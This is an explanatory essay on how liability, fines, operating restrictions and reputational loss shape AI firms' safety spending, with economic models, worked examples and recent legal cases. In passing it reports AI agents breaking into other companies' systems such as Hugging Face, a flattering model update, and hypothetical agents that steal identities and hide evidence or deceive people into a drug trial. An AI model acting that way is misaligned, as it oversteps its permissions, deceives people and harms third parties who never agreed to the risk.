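# How the form of a sanction shapes firms' investment in AI safety capacity

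## Safety capacity and the four kinds of sanction

A sanction is a loss that a firm suffers because of unsafe or unlawful conduct. It can come from a court that awards damages, a regulator that levies a fine, an authority that withholds permission to sell, or customers who take their business elsewhere. Economists and lawyers have studied for decades how the prospect of such losses changes what firms spend on preventing accidents, pollution and data theft, and the same question now arises for firms that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The form of a sanction (what triggers it, who imposes it, when it falls and what the firm loses) matters as well as its size. Two equally large sanctions can lead a firm to hire different people, because preparing for a lawsuit is a different job from preparing for an inspection.

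A *developer* trains an AI model. *Frontier developers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work or product, usually a system it bought or licensed from someone else. For example, a bank that uses a purchased model to sort loan applications is a deployer.

### What counts as safety capacity

*Safety capacity* is a firm's lasting means of finding and reducing risks from its AI. It consists of staff, training and internal controls. An *internal control* is a standing procedure that checks or blocks actions. Examples include release reviews, access limits, incident logs and audits.

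The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine AI companies and includes questionnaire answers from five of them. The answers give a fair idea of what safety capacity looks like at a developer. OpenAI lists a team for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious damage, for instance by breaking into a computer network. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported at least one full live emergency drill in the preceding year and a tested ability to return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. The plainest example of an internal control is a release gate, a review that a new model must pass before customers get it. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group for this, but the company's leaders can override it, a power the institute recommends removing. The institute found some testing at xAI but no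 procedure that connects a bad result to the decision to release.

A deployer's capacity looks more ordinary. At the bank, it might consist of tasks that don't require anyone who could train a model. A model risk officer might keep a register of the models in use and decide which need checking. Loan officers would learn how the system tends to go wrong, and a person would review each refusal before it went out.

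The word "lasting" separates capacity from effort spent on a single release. Three weeks of testing before a launch lower the risk of that launch. The capacity is what remains afterwards: the tests, the people who can interpret the results, and the rule that the next model must go through the same process. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update flattered users too much. The withdrawal dealt with one bad update, but the ability to withdraw any model quickly is capacity because it can be used again. Firms can also lose capacity. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former OpenAI researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) had left by August 2024.

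Not all spending on safety makes anything safer. *Substantive* investment lowers the risk itself, while *symbolic* investment mainly shows diligence or manages the aftermath. The same drill can be either, depending on whether anyone fixes the problems it finds.

### The four forms

| Form | Usual trigger | Who imposes it | When it falls | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm to a person or another firm | A court, after the injured party sues | Often years after the harm | Damages and legal costs |
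| Fine | Breach of a rule | A regulator or a court | After an investigation | Money, paid to the state |
| Operating restriction | An unmet condition, a breach, or an official judgement of danger | A licensing body, regulator or government | Before sales begin, or at any time after | Revenue or growth, while the restriction lasts |
| Reputational loss | Bad news about the firm | Customers, investors, staff and partners | Soon after the news, with effects that may linger | Sales, share value, recruits, contracts |

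AI developers already face liability suits. The Future of Life Institute notes that plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that followed conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm. A firm pays for harm under *negligence* only if it failed to take reasonable care, and under *strict liability* even if it was careful. Courts decide what care is reasonable, and they can find a firm negligent even if it followed common industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner was found at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. Both rules have less effect on a *judgment-proof* firm, which could never pay the full damages and so has no reason to worry about the part it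 can't pay.

A firm faces a *harm-based* sanction when it causes damage, and a *conduct-based* sanction, such as a fine, when it breaks a rule, whether or not damage results. In the same way, a careful driver who knocks down a fence may have to pay for it, while a speeding driver can get a ticket without hitting anything. The European Union's AI Act sets rules that apply before anyone has come to harm. It attaches extra duties to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A harm-based sanction leaves the firm to work out which precautions are worth their cost, whereas a conduct-based one directs its spending towards the precautions the rule specifies. That is a drawback where nobody is yet sure which precautions to specify. The international panel led by Bengio, Clare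 and colleagues (2026) describes evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

An *operating restriction* is a refused, suspended or conditional licence, or an order that limits what a firm may sell or how far it may grow. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, on national security grounds, because of concern about what the model could do in cyberattacks. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 for a time to a preview for "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. Neither intervention required a victim or proof that the developer had broken a rule, which makes this form the hardest of the four to place between sanctions triggered by harm and those triggered by conduct.

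*Reputational loss* is what a firm loses because customers, investors, staff or partners change their behaviour after bad news. This loss depends on the news getting out. A *breach notification law* makes firms tell the people affected, and often officials, that personal data was exposed, so it reveals bad news that the firm might otherwise have kept secret.

Real cases usually fall under more than one row of the table. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The complaint is about harm, as in a liability suit, but the plaintiffs are public officials relying on consumer-protection law, which commonly allows for penalties and orders to change a product as well as compensation. The suit also made headlines at once, before any ruling. If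 OpenAI now hires more child-safety staff, it will be hard to tell which of these pressures led it to do so.

A *safe harbour* is a rule that removes or reduces a sanction for firms that have a specified control in place. A *safety framework* is a frontier developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, most of them without any law requiring it. In all these cases, a firm's choice of safety budget starts from the *expected sanction*, which is the loss it would suffer multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

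### Why firms may spend too little without sanctions

Firms have some reasons of their own to make AI safe. A deployer will stop paying for a coding assistant that deletes its files. Some developers have also written wider aims into their corporate charters. Anthropic, for example, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering. But pressure from buyers is weaker for harms that they never feel.

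In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over long periods) broke into other companies' systems. NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), describes the intrusion at the software company Hugging Face as the most serious. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested or watched those agents, even if it is an OpenAI customer. Economists call a cost that falls on a third party an externality. The price does not include it, so a firm that counts only its own profits will spend too little on avoiding it. Such harm can also be hard to trace. OpenAI spent months reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected, which suggests that at least some of them did not know they had been affected. Someone who cannot tell that an AI system caused a loss, or whose system it was, cannot sue the firm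 responsible or stop buying from it.

The delay between a flaw and its harm also weakens the incentive to invest in testing. If a flaw in this year's model causes harm three years from now, the managers who saved money on testing may have left. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a developer that holds a model back for another month of tests gives its rivals a month to get ahead. Kierans and colleagues make this argument about frontier developers in general. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes Anthropic to be saying much the same about itself in its filing: it will let outside evaluators in, but it will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

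Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful on one point. They argue that developers who document their safety work well would be less exposed to liability and have better access to insurance and finance. Their evidence comes from nuclear power, where interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggested this. It may not apply to AI, because insurers and courts have had decades to learn what a well-run reactor looks like and have much less experience with AI.

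### Measuring capacity from outside

To find out whether a sanction changed a firm's safety capacity, researchers first have to measure that capacity, and all the available measures are indirect.

Headcount is the obvious place to start, but it depends on who is counted as safety staff. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety is counted either as a whole person or not at all. Headcount also gives every employee the same weight, so it doesn't show what roles or experience a firm loses when people leave. For example, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the employees called a pretext. NPR reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that one was the technical contact for the outside researchers who examined it.

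Job postings are public and frequent, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* keeps a daily archive of those at Anthropic and OpenAI. But postings show only that a company intends to hire. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that a single listing may produce ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 open roles might be large and growing or might not exist yet.

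A budget would be a better measure than either, because it also covers equipment and computing time, but firms rarely publish one, and their accountants decide what counts as "safety". Studies of cybersecurity sometimes use the age of a firm's software instead. Outsiders can often see which version of a program a web server runs, and an old version usually has known, unpatched vulnerabilities. The measure is crude, but firms cannot easily manipulate it.

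AI has no settled equivalent. The closest may be whether a developer released the same model it tested. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they had. Google DeepMind acknowledged making very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests, and the summary published with the model did not mention them. Outsiders mostly have to trust developers on this, whereas they can check the age of a web server themselves.

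Audits are the most thorough, since an auditor can see whether people follow a procedure as well as whether it exists. They also depend on access. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, look through internal records of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the resulting report called the investigation "brief".

### What AI developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff they had in each safety team. Z.ai answered "10+", all working on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and the published answers contain no figure for Google DeepMind. The other four companies in the index did not return the questionnaire.

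Outsiders have therefore made their own counts. Olson (2026) gives a self-described rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to a summary of the column, four laboratories have about 373 full-time safety staff in total, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the differences between companies are less reliable because each company defines "safety" differently.

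Job postings give some indication of firms' priorities. Denain and Hutcheson found that in early March 2026, research of all kinds made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They do not separate safety research from other research. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, based on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that safety-relevant openings fell over a year at OpenAI and rose at Google DeepMind. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses publication counts to compare companies, but warns that an entry in an index of papers and a post on a company blog are not equivalent. The companies' uncertainty ranges also overlap or nearly do.

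There is even less information about spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* mentions that OpenAI was offering as much as $445,000 a year, before any extras, for someone to study chemical and biological dangers. Three hundred people on that salary would cost about $134 million a year, which is less than 1% of the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives as Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone. This estimate leaves out share awards and, more importantly, computing. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and outsiders would most like to know how much of that goes to safety work.

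The largest published sum even loosely connected to safety comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the company. It has committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, and promised in March 2026 to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. The resilience money supports independent testing, industry standards and research, which may well be useful, but it is not a budget for OpenAI's own controls.

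Disclosure does not seem to be improving either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, fell in 2025 after rising in 2024.

### Separating a sanction's effect from a trend

Even with good figures, a rise in safety staff after a new law would be weak evidence that the law caused it, because the firm might have been hiring anyway. Researchers usually address this with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group subject to a new rule with the change in a group that is not. Suppose a country introduces fines for poor data security, and the average firm there goes from 10 security staff to 16, while similar firms abroad go from 10 to 14. Researchers take the foreign rise of 4 as what would have happened without the fines, and attribute the remaining 2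 to the fines. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which researchers check, as far as they can, by looking at the years before it.

This method is poorly suited to frontier developers. There are perhaps a dozen of them, they sell in many of the same markets, and a major rule tends to reach most of them together, which leaves hardly any unaffected firms for comparison. Breach notification laws were much easier to study because American states adopted them one after another over some fifteen years, and they covered thousands of firms. This is the main reason the best measurements of how sanctions change protective spending come from cybersecurity. Like the harm from AI, the harm from a data breach falls largely on people outside the firm and is hard to trace. But security managers know roughly what to buy with a larger budget, while there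 is much less agreement on what to buy to reduce the severe risks of frontier AI. Findings about how much firms spend will therefore apply to AI more reliably than findings about how much that spending improved safety.

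## How an expected sanction becomes a safety budget

Economists usually explain safety spending with a model of one firm that wants to keep its total costs down. Each year the firm chooses an amount K to spend on safety. The more it spends, the lower p(K), the chance that its product causes serious harm that year. L is what the firm expects to lose if the harm does occur. The firm picks the K that minimises

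K + p(K)L

The second term is the year's expected sanction. L already accounts for the chance that the firm never pays, so if a court would award 1,000 but the firm has a 40% chance of having to pay, L is 400.

The first safety measures a firm buys usually do more good than later ones. A firm that follows the model therefore keeps adding to its safety budget until the last dollar reduces the expected sanction by exactly one dollar (−p′(K)L = 1), even if it does not care at all about the people it might hurt.

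The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of conviction and the punishment that follows. For someone who is indifferent to risk, only the product of chance and punishment matters, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters exactly as much as a 50% chance of a $200 fine. Police and courts cost money, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing, because someone else receives what the offender pays. The cheapest policy would then be to catch very few offenders and give them enormous fines. People with experience of the courts tended to think that the chance of punishment deters more than its severity, and Becker showed that this would be true of offenders who like risk.

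*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) applies the formula above to accidents, with L = q · min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues, h the harm and y the firm's assets. The firm minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where x is its spending on care. Liability leads to too little care whenever victims may not sue or the firm could not pay for the full harm.

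### A worked example

The following figures are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. A developer that spends nothing on safety has a 10% chance each year of causing a harm of 1,000. Every 20 it spends removes about 63% of the remaining chance, so p(K) = 0.10 exp(−K/20). The best budget is then

K = 20 ln(L/200)

and zero if L is 200 or less. The cut-off exists because the first million lowers the chance of harm by about half a percentage point, and half a percent of 200 is one million. Below that, even the most useful million costs the firm more than it saves.

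| What the firm faces if harm occurs | L | Safety budget K | Yearly chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for the whole harm of 1,000 | 1,000 | 32.2 | 2.0% |
| 40% chance that a court holds it liable for 1,000 | 400 | 13.9 | 5.0% |
| The same 40% chance, but it has only 300 to lose | 120 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 50% chance of a suspension that costs it 2,000 | 1,000 | 32.2 | 2.0% |
| 20% chance of a reputational loss of 1,500 | 300 | 8.1 | 6.7% |

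If the harm is 1,000, the budget of 32.2 is also best for society, because it minimizes the sum of safety spending and expected harm, at 52.2 a year. With a 40% chance of liability, the firm spends 18.3 less on safety, and expected harm rises by 30.

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the textbook correction that if a firm pays only with probability q, courts should multiply the damages by 1/q. Damages of 2,500 at a 40% chance bring L back to 1,000. But higher damages don't affect the judgment-proof firm in the third row, which can lose at most 300 whatever the court awards. Doubling its chance of liability to 80% helps a little, raising L to 240 and the budget to 3.6. So for a firm with few assets, the courtroom wisdom that certainty beats severity holds even if the firm has no taste for risk. Other legal remedies for such firms include compulsory insurance, and *When Does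 Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental liability that the judgment-proof problem is real.

A suspension leads to the same budget as full liability here, even though it compensates no one. But it works only if the firm's business is valuable enough. If the whole company is worth 300, a 50% chance of losing it makes L only 150, and the firm again spends nothing on safety.

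When several sanctions threaten the same firm, its safety budget is not the sum of the separate budgets in the table. A large developer that faces the 40% chance of liability, the suspension and the reputational loss together has an L of 1,700 and spends 42.8, whereas the three separate budgets total 54.2. The 42.8 is still more than the 32.2 that the harm itself justifies. For a firm near the cut-off, the combined budget can be larger than the sum. Two threats with an L of 120 and 150 lead to no spending separately, but together they lead the firm to spend 6.0. The measured effect of a new penalty therefore depends partly on which other sanctions the firms already faced. This is a reason to be careful about applying an estimate from one industry to another, even where the penalties look alike.

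### A fine for missing a control

A conduct-based fine changes the calculation, because the firm can owe it in a year when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a rule requires a control that costs 10 a year, and the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing if a firm goes without it. If the firm has no other reason to comply, it will do so once the expected fine is at least 10, so the fine itself must be at least 20.

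That fine is small compared with the other sums in the example. A court that could penalise the missing control only after an accident would have to demand 250, because the firm would face a 10% chance of harm each year and then a 40% chance of liability, or 4% a year overall. Shavell (2012) compares regulation with negligence on this point and notes that the smaller fine requires somebody to check firms that have harmed no one. Under negligence, the authorities examine a firm's conduct only after harm occurs, which makes enforcement cheaper and suggests that a court should look at each case more closely than an inspector does.

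A smaller fine is enough if the firm has other reasons to want the control. If the required control works as well as any other safety spending, it saves the firm with only 300 to lose 4.7 a year in expected damages, so a fine of about 10.6 is enough. No fine is needed for a firm that would have bought the control anyway.

But raising the fine from 20 to 200 adds no further safety in this model, because the firm installs the control and does nothing more. Under a harm-based sanction, the budget keeps rising with L, though more and more slowly.

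### Choosing between liability and safety rules

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) names four considerations that determine whether society should rely on liability or on rules: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm they cause, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

If firms understand their own risks better than officials do, that favours liability. In Shavell's earlier formal model, the regulator knows the average harm that firms might cause but not the harm each might cause, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Suppose two developers are like the one in the worked example, except that an accident would do harm of 400 at one and 1,600 at the other. A regulator who knows only the average of 1,000 will require both to spend 32.2, which is too much for the safer developer and too little for the more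 dangerous one. The safer developer should spend 13.9 and the more dangerous one 41.6, and full liability would lead each to spend that amount.

But full liability is rare. If the chance of having to pay is 40%, the safer developer spends nothing and the dangerous one spends 23.3, so the uniform rule looks much better. Shavell's main result is that liability and a uniform rule usually work best together. If the chance of liability is 80%, the dangerous developer spends 37.1, more than the required 32.2, so the regulator can relax the standard somewhat for everyone else.

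Running costs are harder to compare. Liability costs nothing to administer until someone is hurt, whereas inspectors draw salaries every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell thought that practice broadly followed these considerations, with liability governing ordinary accidents and regulation governing serious hazards to health and the environment. Severe harm from frontier AI resembles the environmental cases in that it could exceed what a developer owns and victims may be unable to trace it. Both features favour regulation. Developers know their own models far better than any official does, which favours liability, but less strongly than in an industry such as trucking, because developers don't know how large the gravest risks are either.

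### What share of a loss is worth spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their best-known result is that the firm should spend at most about 37% of the loss it would expect without additional spending.

Their model is the one above in different notation. An attack succeeds with probability v if the firm adds no security, and with probability S(z, v) if it spends z. L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. The firm maximises its net benefit,

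[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that perfectly safe information stays safe, that the chance of a breach remains v if the firm spends nothing, and that each extra dollar reduces the chance by less than the dollar before it. They also assume that enough spending can bring the chance as close to zero as the firm likes. These assumptions imply only that the firm should spend less than vL, its whole expected loss. To get the lower limit of 1/e (about 36.8%) of vL, they had to choose particular forms for S. They proved it for two families of functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. The best amount to spend is often well below this limit. In the first family with β = 1, for example, it never exceeds 25% of vL.

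In the second family, the best budget first rises as information becomes more vulnerable, then falls back to zero, because nearly indefensible information costs too much to defend. If AI safeguards work like this, a developer that counts only its own costs might sensibly neglect the system that is hardest to secure.

As a share of the expected loss, the budget in the worked example is 35% when L is 400, peaks at 36.8% when L is about 544, and falls to 32% when L is 1,000. The share reaches the limit because the example uses an exponential curve, on which each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk.

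Gordon and Loeb left open whether 1/e was a limit for every function that met their assumptions. Four years later, Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it wasn't, by constructing functions that satisfy all the original assumptions and for which a firm should spend up to half the expected loss. By dropping one technical condition, on the smoothness of the curve, Willemson got arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples, but they departed further from the original assumptions. Willemson's functions let the firm remove almost all of the threat at a finite price. If a firm expects to lose $100 and can remove the whole risk for $99, with each dollar reducing the risk by about the same amount, it should spend the $99.

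A later proof, reported in *SECAdvisor* (2023), shows that the limit holds when the breach function is log-convex, which means that no extra dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Whether real security spending behaves this way is an empirical question, and Willemson saw no reason to think that either of the original families of breach functions matched any real case. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss.

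37% would be a poor benchmark for an AI safety budget. The formula includes only the firm's own losses. Gordon and Loeb also explicitly excluded catastrophic losses, because a firm that could lose everything would not be indifferent to risk. They assumed the firm already had some security staff and equipment, so that even a small extra sum would help.

That last assumption matters a good deal for a young developer. Suppose the firm in the worked example has to pay 15 to set up a testing team before any other spending has an effect. The cut-off then rises from an L of 200 to about 554, and the firm with a 40% chance of liability, which would have spent 13.9, spends nothing. A moderate sanction may therefore lead to no safety spending, while a somewhat larger one would lead the firm to set up and fund a full testing team.

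### What the model leaves out

In the simple model, a harm-based sanction affects the budget only through L, so a lawsuit, a suspension and a scandal with the same L all lead to the same spending, whether the loss comes next week or in five years. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their one-period version ignores the value of time and the advantage of moving first. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) adds that it also omits perverse incentives and the arrival of new technology. Most of the practical differences between forms of sanction come from factors like these, which the model leaves out.

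A developer needs time to find people, train them and let them learn its systems, whereas the formula assumes that money spent this year protects the firm this year. Managers who invest in a team are therefore betting that the sanction will still exist when the team is ready. If they think there is an even chance of that, an L of 1,000 counts as 500 and the budget drops from 32.2 to 18.3. A firm facing an order that a government might reverse within weeks would naturally bring in contractors. A long-settled liability rule should lead it to build more permanent capacity, even if the order would cost it just as much.

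The same staff also work on many releases, but the formula treats each release as a separate problem. Suppose the developer sells two products, each with an L of 1,000, and everything it learns from testing one applies to the other. It should spend 46.1 in total, or about 23 per product, instead of the 32.2 it would spend on each if they were separate. A large developer may thus have a bigger safety department than a small one and still spend less on each release, without being any more careless. The size of this effect depends on how much of the work carries over to other releases. A library of tests carries over, but most of the time spent reading one model's answers is useful only for that model.

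Managers may underestimate p(K). Few of them will have seen a severe accident in their own firm, and they can easily treat a 10% chance as if it were 2%, which in the example is enough to cut the budget from 32.2 to zero. Shavell's 1983 paper extends the model to firms that underestimate the risk. These firms take even less care than their chance of escaping liability would predict, and a regulator with better information can correct this by raising the required standard. Underestimation is less of a problem with fines after routine inspections, because a manager who faces a 50% chance of detection every year will soon learn that it is real. Delay in paying the sanction reduces the budget less than underestimation does. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year and expects to pay 1,000 three years after the harm still spends 26.5.

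The formula counts only what the firm pays for staff and equipment, but competition adds to the cost of safety. If every million spent on safety also loses the firm half a million in sales to rivals, the best budget falls to 24.1. A condition that all developers must meet before they sell removes most of this extra cost, because nobody gets ahead by skipping it, whereas a lawsuit against a single firm does not. For frontier developers this may be the strongest argument for licences, provided that the condition binds everyone. A sanction's effects on competitors and customers can also change L. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, a model provider may be able to pass its liability on through higher fees.

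The safety budget also depends on who in the firm sets it. The product team gains from an early launch, while the damages come out of another budget. If the team bears only a quarter of an L of 1,000, it will choose to spend 4.5, even though the company as a whole would want 32.2. In the pure theory, every firm would take just enough care to avoid being found negligent. Shavell's 2008 survey lists firms' imperfect control over their employees among the reasons why courts still find negligence. A release gate helps if the people who run it are held accountable for the losses. So does a sanction that affects the product team directly, such as a suspension of the product it has just launched.

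Finally, the firm in the model can reduce its expected sanction only by making harm less likely. A real firm can also reduce the chance that it pays for harm that occurs. Suppose the developer that faces the full 1,000 could spend 10 on lawyers and careful paperwork and so cut its chance of being held liable, if harm occurs, to 40%. It would do so, because its total costs would fall from 52.2 to 43.9. Its safety budget would fall from 32.2 to 13.9, and the chance of harm would rise from 2% to 5%.

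## Liability: paying for harm after it happens

Liability affects a firm's safety budget through a long series of steps. Somebody suffers harm, works out that an AI system was involved, and sues. The court must decide whether the firm was at fault and whether it caused the harm. An award or, more often, a settlement follows, and an insurer may pay some of it. Managers weigh only the part left for the firm to pay against the cost of another tester.

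The reductions at each step compound. Suppose that half of all victims learn that AI was involved, half of those sue, and 40% of those who sue recover their full loss. The firm then expects to pay 10% of the harm it causes. In the worked example above, a harm of 1,000 gives an L of 100, and the developer spends nothing on safety.

### Where claims drop out

Many victims never sue because they cannot trace the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. Other harms give nobody a legal claim. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) wants liability to be central to AI governance but accepts that it would rarely cover election misinformation. It would not cover a developer that helps slower rivals catch up by publishing technical details, even if the leaders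 then take fewer precautions to stay ahead. Liability also gives a firm little reason to pay for safety research that every competitor could copy.

Plaintiffs have to prove causation, and usually that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI has contested both. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a court accepts either argument,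 the quality of OpenAI's testing hardly affects the outcome.

A plaintiff can sometimes win even when the AI model is opaque. The law professor Anat Lior points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. Fault is harder to infer from months of conversation with a chatbot, because there is no comparably clear violation.

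Most viable claims settle before judgment, and those that don't can take years or decades. A settlement costs the firm money but produces no ruling on which precautions would have been enough, so other developers learn only that such claims are expensive. Still, van der Merwe and colleagues note that the threat of slow, costly litigation can by itself make firms more careful.

### Negligence and strict liability

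Courts give a lot of weight to evidence about industry standards in negligence cases, so a developer that skipped a test all its rivals run would have trouble defending itself. Negligence liability therefore encourages precautions that leave a record, such as release reviews, incident logs and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

In negligence cases, courts tend to ask narrow questions. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent. It therefore gains from any precaution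 that saves more in expected damages than it costs, including a change of architecture or a longer internal trial, even if no judge would have thought to ask for it.

In the worked example, suppose the industry custom is to spend 13.9 on safety, and courts accept that as reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer would stop there, with a 5% yearly chance of harm, because spending more would save it nothing. Under strict liability, if it always had to pay for the harm, it would spend 32.2 and reduce the chance to 2%.

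But negligence does better when many victims fail to sue. Suppose courts demand the full 32.2, and a developer that falls short has a 40% chance of having to pay for any harm. Falling short would cost it at least 33.9 (13.9 for safety and 20 in expected damages), so it is better off complying. With the same 40% chance under strict liability, it spends only 13.9. The difference arises because a firm that meets the standard owes no damages under negligence, which gives it more reason to spend the full amount. With frontier AI, courts don't know where to set the standard, which weakens negligence, and many victims don't sue, which weakens strict liability.

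American courts will probably keep applying a negligence standard to AI. In August 2026 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while norms for these practices are still forming. Calo still thinks negligence can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Van der Merwe and colleagues are also doubtful about the main existing route to strict liability, the rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as storing explosives. Frontier AI might conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add new activities to this category.

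Legislatures could go further. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would cover cases where a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be wrongful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model had intended it or could have foreseen it.

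If a chatbot counts as a product, plaintiffs can also use product liability law, which has well-developed rules on defective designs and missing warnings, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains. Some of these rules impose strict liability, while others resemble negligence, and the mix varies by state. The European Union has chosen product liability, and from December 2026 a new directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

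### Harm larger than the firm

Neither rule does much to deter a judgment-proof firm. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A firm that could pay at most $50 billion would have no financial reason to keep a disaster the size of Katrina from becoming one the size of the pandemic.

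*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found this problem less serious than its author, Cristian Trout, had expected. Trout asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt each of the main developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Many smaller startups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors just after losing a huge lawsuit.

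Those figures date from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year. The company took in more than eight times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so $20 billion is now less than four months' revenue. Revenue is not the same as available cash, but the growth makes Trout's conclusion look stronger for the largest startups. The conclusion still holds only for a loss of about $20 billion, which Trout chose because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Every developer is judgment-proof against a loss on the scale of the pandemic.

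Trout thinks the race for market share distorts safety spending more than judgment-proofness does, and that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. This is an intuition, though it fits what the two companies spend to stay ahead.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. The company would compensate the injured participants and also pay punitive damages for deploying a system that deceives people to reach its goals.

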